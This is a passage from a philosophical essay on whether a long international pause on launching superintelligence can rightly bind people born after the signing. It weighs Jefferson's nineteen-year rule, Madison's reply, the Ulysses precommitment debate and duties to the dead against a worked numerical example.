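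The largest difficulty is measuring the risk. Reviewers who wanted year 26.9 for the sake of the newcomers could get it without breaking the clause. If they appointed cautious experts who put the launch risk in year 20 at 49 per cent instead of 44, the signers' own formula would produce the later date. Reviewers who wanted an early launch could likewise appoint optimistic experts. Nobody can currently measure the risk from superintelligence to within five percentage points, so an outsider could not tell whether the reviewers had changed the estimate because of new evidence or to serve a different population.

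## Whether people born later are bound by the agreement

No clause can stop reviewers who are determined to evade it, so a long pause also depends on whether people born after the signing ought to keep an agreement they never made. The American founders argued about a similar question while France was writing its first constitution. In *Letter from Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, dated 6 September 1789, Jefferson argued that one generation has no right to bind another.

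### Jefferson's nineteen years

Jefferson argued from the principle that the earth belongs "in usufruct to the living". A usufruct is a right to use property and keep what it yields without using it up. If a man could pledge his land for debts that outlived him, he could spend the income of several future generations, and the land would belong to the dead. Jefferson thought the same was true of whole societies. He compared two successive generations to two independent nations because no authority stands above them.

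To find out how long an agreement could last, Thomas Jefferson first imagined a generation whose members all turn 21 on the same day and all die 34 years later. At 21 they could bind themselves for 34 years, and at 54 for only one. Because real generations overlap, he then set the agreement to expire once most of the adults who made it had died.

Jefferson took the ages at death from a table by the French naturalist Buffon, which covered 23,994 deaths. A society with that many births a year and the same pattern of deaths would have 617,703 members, 348,417 of them over 21. Half of the whole population would be dead in 24 years and 8 months, and half of the adults in 18 years and 8 months, which Jefferson rounded up to 19 years. He concluded that no nation could validly contract a debt for longer than that, and that every law and constitution expires after 19 years. He called enforcing one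 for longer "an act of force and not of right".

A 20-year pause would have exceeded this rule's limit by a year in Jefferson's time, but people now live much longer. In the worked example with age-dependent death rates, about 36 per cent of the people aged 21 or over at the signing have died by year 20, half by year 29 and 64 per cent by year 40. Real death rates are lower than in the example, so the limit today is probably between 30 and 40 years. Jefferson's reasoning therefore allows a 20-year pause today, but a 40-year pause would probably continue after the agreement had stopped being binding.

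If the year-42 treaty lapsed in year 29 unless the living renewed it, existing people would have little reason to renew it, since they would have wanted a launch from year 28 onwards. They would get almost the date they preferred, and longtermists would get almost nothing from the bargain. Years 28 and 29 are close only by coincidence, but any expiry date well before year 42 would weaken the longtermists' position in the same way.

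Jefferson expected the objection that a power of repeal leaves later generations just as free as an expiry date would. He replied that a majority can't easily use that power, because the people can't assemble, their representatives don't represent them equally, and factions and bribery get in the way. He concluded that a law that lapses by itself is easier to control than one that somebody has to repeal. His argument supports automatic expiry for an AI pause, and it implies that a pause without an end date may continue after most people have stopped wanting it.

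### Madison's reply

In *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, dated 4 February 1790, Madison called Jefferson's idea a great one but said it didn't fit the way societies work. He doubted that a constitution remade at fixed intervals could keep the respect that comes with age. Each revision might create factions that would not otherwise exist, and a failure to agree in time would leave the country without a government.

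If ordinary laws expired on a set date, property would lose value as the date approached, because most property rights depend on those laws. People would work less steadily because they couldn't rely on the rules, and the shrewdest would profit at everyone else's expense. A pause that lapsed every 19 years would have similar effects. Developers would stockpile chips in the last years of each term, and a company that correctly guessed the result of the renewal vote could gain a decisive lead.

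Madison also argued that successors inherit benefits along with burdens. The living have a natural title only to the earth in its natural state. The dead improved it, and those who use the improvements owe something in return. A nation may borrow to repel an invader whose conquest would harm many later generations, and 19 years may be too short to repay the loan. Madison's test was whether the burdens the living inherit exceed the benefits that came with them.

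The year-42 treaty passes this test in the worked example. In year 20, people inherit a launch risk of 44 per cent instead of 80. If they keep the treaty, they can expect about 746 more years of life each. If they instead launch in year 26.9, their own best date, they can expect about 812, so they lose about 66 years by keeping the treaty. But if earlier people had done no safety work, they could have expected only about 570 years, even with the best launch date. They therefore gain about 240 years from the lower risk, nearly four times what they lose by keeping the treaty.

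Even this cost falls mainly on people who were alive at the signing. Until about year 40, people born after the signing do at least as well on average under the treaty as they would with an immediate launch, because they are young enough to benefit from a safer launch later. The people with the most to gain by breaking the treaty are elderly survivors of the generation that signed it, whereas Jefferson worried that the dead would burden the young. His worry would apply much better to a treaty that set the launch for year 23.5, because people born after the signing would then do better if the launch came later.

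Madison's last argument was that people can agree tacitly. He thought we may infer assent to an established law where nobody actively objects. Otherwise every law would need a new vote whenever someone came of age. Majority rule itself depends on an earlier agreement to accept it, which people born later have never expressly made.

Tacit assent can explain why a pause stays in force between reviews, but it helps much less when many people at a review openly want to end the pause. Madison's point about majority rule still applies to them. If 51 per cent of the reviewers vote to launch, they rely on an inherited voting rule to bind the other 49 per cent. They can't reject the treaty merely because they inherited it, unless they also give up the rule that entitles them to decide.

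Madison didn't reject Jefferson's principle altogether. He wrote that he would gladly see the United States announce it to discourage each generation from imposing unjust or unnecessary burdens on its successors, but he had little hope that it would.

### Ulysses and the constitution

Holmes (1988), in *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy*, asks why a constitutional framework ratified two centuries ago should have such power over people's lives today. As Kis (2009) explains it in *Constitutional Precommitment Revisited*, Holmes's answer is that a crowd of individuals can't act together until they have a settled way of making decisions. If the procedure were always open to challenge, they would never get as far as deciding anything else. By making the procedure hard to change, the founders enable later generations to govern themselves.

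This defence covers only the parts of a pause treaty that give people in year 20 a way to decide together, such as rules about who reviews the pause, when they meet and how they vote. A rule that the launch must take place in year 42 needs some other justification, because it makes the decision for them.

One possible analogy is the story of Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens' song without swimming to his death. He ordered them to ignore any later plea to untie him. *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), by the political theorist Jon Elster, quotes an early political use of the story. The philosopher Spinoza wrote that kings follow Ulysses' example when they tell judges to ignore unlawful royal commands.

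Jeremy Waldron rejects the comparison with Ulysses in *Precommitment and Disagreement* (1998). As Kis presents the argument, Ulysses has good reason to trust his earlier judgement because the Sirens' song will derange him. Citizens who later disagree with a constitution's framers are usually as sane as the framers were. The balance of opinion has changed, and the earlier majority has no special claim to speak for the community. A society that fears a passing panic can require a delay before a vote takes effect, without binding later generations for decades.

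Ulysses also gave his crew exact instructions, whereas judges have to interpret abstract principles. Waldron concludes that judges are exercising their own judgement, not simply carrying out the community's earlier will. A launch board that had to decide whether a system was "safe" would face the same objection. A board told to launch when the risk reached 22 per cent would be closer to Ulysses' crew, although its members would still have to estimate the risk.

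Waldron's first objection is especially strong when generations turn over. Reviewers in year 20 choose a later date because they count children whom the signers left out, and they may know more than the signers did about the risk. Their judgment isn't impaired the way Ulysses' was by the Sirens' song. Impatience just before a launch is closer to that kind of impairment, but a delay of a year or two might be enough to deal with it.

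Kis replies that a community can have reason to bind itself even if everyone stays rational. If one procedure is more likely than another to produce good decisions, the community may protect it from easy change. He adds that Waldron's objections would also count against elected parliaments, because their members are a small minority of citizens and use their own judgement. Yet Waldron accepts parliaments as a form of self-government. Kis's reply could justify a careful review process for a pause, but it is harder to use in defence of the original date, because the signers chose it with 20 years' less evidence.

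Elster once treated independent central banks and regular elections as ways for a society to bind itself. In *Ulises revisitado*, a Spanish version of an essay he describes as partly self-criticism, he says he took this idea more seriously than it deserved. He quotes his mentor, the historian Jens Arup Seip, who said that in politics people never try to bind themselves, only others. Elster calls this too extreme but nearer the truth than the view that constitutions are essentially acts of self-restraint.

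Elster's examples show how a rule presented as self-restraint can actually restrain other people. The French assembly of 1791 barred the king from moving troops within about 59 kilometres of the legislature, but the king had no part in making the rule. In a hypothetical example, 51 per cent of a constitutional assembly favour strong property rights and expect to lose their majority soon, so they use it to require a 67 per cent vote for any change. Elster accepts some cases as real self-binding, such as the decision of Hungary's constituent assembly in 1989–90 to create a court that could strike down parliament's laws.

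SKEMA's *Ulysses Bound to His Mast* reports that Elster, in *Ulysses Unbound*, stresses that Ulysses binds only himself, while a constituent assembly mainly binds future generations who never agreed. A pause at first binds the people who agreed to it, but gradually comes to bind others. In the worked example, people alive at the signing make up 69 per cent of the population in year 20 and 44 per cent in year 40. Many of them were children at the signing and had no vote.

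Elster also points out that nothing outside a society can hold it to its commitments, apart from international bodies with enforcement powers, such as the International Monetary Fund. Such a body could help enforce a national pause, but a worldwide pause would have nothing comparable outside it.

SKEMA answers Elster's objection with the standard legal view that the state is a single continuing person. France in 2026 is legally the same state that signed the Montreux Convention in 1936, so it is still bound by it. This explains why a treaty remains valid after its signers die, but not why the living ought to keep that rule. Jefferson had made this point about private debts, arguing that an heir owes nothing under natural law and pays because society has found it convenient to make him do so.

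### Promises to people who have died

Successors might have a duty to the people who waited. Under the year-42 treaty, existing people agree not to launch before year 42, and longtermists agree not to delay the launch beyond it. By year 42, more than half of the people alive at the signing have died.

Philosophers disagree about whether anyone can wrong the dead. A dead person can't suffer or notice a broken promise, and it is hard to say when the harm would happen or to whom. But most people would think badly of a man who promised his dying mother to keep her letters and burned them after the funeral. If he wronged anyone, he wronged the woman who trusted him while she was alive, because burning the letters made it true that her trust was misplaced.

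Even if we can wrong the dead, the two sides of the bargain don't have equal claims. A woman who holds the existing-people view and dies in year 35 wanted a launch in year 23.5, which might have saved her, but waited because the treaty required it. If her successors later extend the pause to year 60, they take no years of life from her, because she would have died before the agreed launch in year 42 anyway. A longtermist who also dies in year 35 gave up a launch in year 60 in return for an agreement that would keep the risk down. If her successors launch in year 36, they endanger the future she cared about. The longtermist's aim can still fail after her death, but the first woman's hope of living longer has already failed. The difference would shrink if the first woman had also waited for her grandchildren's sake.

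A wish alone seems a weak basis for a duty. In one of Pettigrew's examples, Blandine wanted for years to be a musician but has lost all interest and now wants to study physics. A university offers her a place on the same day that some friends invite her to join their band. Her old ambition seems to give her little reason to say yes. She seems to have more reason if her friends turned down other work because she had promised to join them. The people who waited during a pause are more like these friends, since they gave something up because they relied on the agreement.

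But Blandine would have made that promise herself, whereas people born during the pause promised nothing. They could take on the duty by continuing to act through the same state and claiming its rights under other treaties. They also have a practical reason to keep the agreement, because nobody will make sacrifices for a long agreement if each generation drops its predecessors' promises. This reason weakens just before a launch, because a failed launch would leave nobody to make agreements, and after a successful one people may never need another pause of this kind.

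### Fairness and unrequested benefits

The argument from fairness applies even to people who never promised to wait. Earlier people waited, and many of them died while the launch risk fell. People born later benefit from the lower risk, so it seems unfair for them to refuse their share of the waiting.

A common objection is that we don't owe anything for benefits we didn't ask for. A neighbour who paints our fence without asking can't send us a bill. Likewise, people born during the pause couldn't refuse the lower risk. But reviewers who launch in year 30 also use that safety, which others waited for, to get something they want. They are more like a homeowner who sells the house for more because the fence was painted.

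The signers' motives also matter. Signers who strictly held the existing-people view gave no weight to the unborn, so any benefit to later people was a side effect, and these signers can hardly appeal to a fair exchange with them. Longtermists have a better claim to such an exchange because they waited partly for later people's sake.

Another reply uses the non-identity problem. Most people born during a long pause would not have existed without it, so they can't say that the pause made them worse off. This answers the complaint that the signers harmed them, but it doesn't give them a duty to finish the pause. Similarly, a son whose parents conceived him to work on the family farm has no duty to spend his life farming, even though he would not otherwise have been born.

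Non-identity also reduces the benefit for which successors owe something in return. The girl born in year 8 would not exist without the pause, because it led her parents to meet. If existing can't be better for her than never existing, the waiting before her birth did her no good, although the launch risk fell from 80 to 63 per cent in those years. She did benefit from the further fall to 44 per cent by year 20, because she was alive and an earlier launch would have exposed her to more danger. She therefore owes about half as much as the whole fall in risk suggests.

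Fairness may require reviewers to give the agreement some weight, but it doesn't justify choosing year 42 over year 45 either. Successors can't repay people who have died and can only pass a similar benefit on to others. If each generation had to reduce the risk for the next, as its predecessors had done, that duty could justify extending the pause beyond year 42, which would break the treaty's second promise.

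### What the existing-people view can accept

Someone who holds the existing-people view strictly can't accept most of these reasons. On that view, signers who have died no longer count, so their wishes, the promises made to them and the years they gave up provide no direct reason to keep the date.

On this view, there can still be indirect reasons to keep the treaty. A breach might start an arms race or make the living less willing to trust each other, and both would harm people who count. The interests of survivors from the original cohort can also count. In year 30 of the worked example, 56 per cent of that cohort are still alive, but each would gain about 120 years from an immediate launch, so their interests favour breaking the treaty.

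Living longtermists could still object that the treaty was a promise to them, but this objection has little weight on a view that ranks outcomes only by how long and how well people live. Someone could combine the existing-people view with a separate duty to keep promises to living people, which would make the treaty safer while its longtermist signers survived. The duty would weaken as they died, and by the later years of a 40-year pause it would be owed to few people. For the duty to outlast the signers, the dead would have to count in some way, which the strict view doesn't allow.

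### Whether a launch binds later people more than a pause

Reviewers who extend a pause in year 42 can end it in year 43, but if they launch, neither they nor anyone after them can undo it. On this argument, a launch restricts later people far more than any treaty does, so someone who dislikes binding successors should prefer to extend the pause when in doubt.

Jefferson's principle gives this argument some support. He allowed the living to manage the earth as they pleased during their usufruct, but a usufruct doesn't include a right to destroy the property, which is hard to reconcile with a launch that has a one-in-three chance of killing everyone. A successful launch would also bind later people, who would be born into a world reshaped by a system they had no part in choosing. Even when no legal procedure can amend a clause, Elster notes, people can still act outside the constitution, but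 a failed launch would leave no one alive to do so.

The fixed dates in the worked example leave out another benefit of waiting. If reviewers might learn next year that the launch risk is much higher or lower than they believe, postponing the choice lets them use that information, which they can't do once they have launched.

But an extension may be harder to reverse than it looks. Jefferson's reasons for distrusting the power of repeal also apply to a pause that continues by default. For reasons of their own, officials can block a vote to end the pause or renew it each year. Each decision can look temporary even if the pause ends up lasting a lifetime.

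The more basic reply is that delay is as final as a launch for the people who die during it. At present death rates, about 62 million people would die during a one-year extension. The survivors can reverse the policy the next year, but those who died will have lost their chance of a cure. An 85-year-old who votes against an extension and loses may die before the next vote.

A failed launch kills everyone, while a year's delay harms only those who die that year, but the existing-people view already accounts for this difference in numbers. In year 28.2 of the worked example, waiting another year does as much harm as good, even though a launch is irreversible. Extending the pause at that point requires another reason, such as the interests of people not yet born or the prospect of learning more about the risk.
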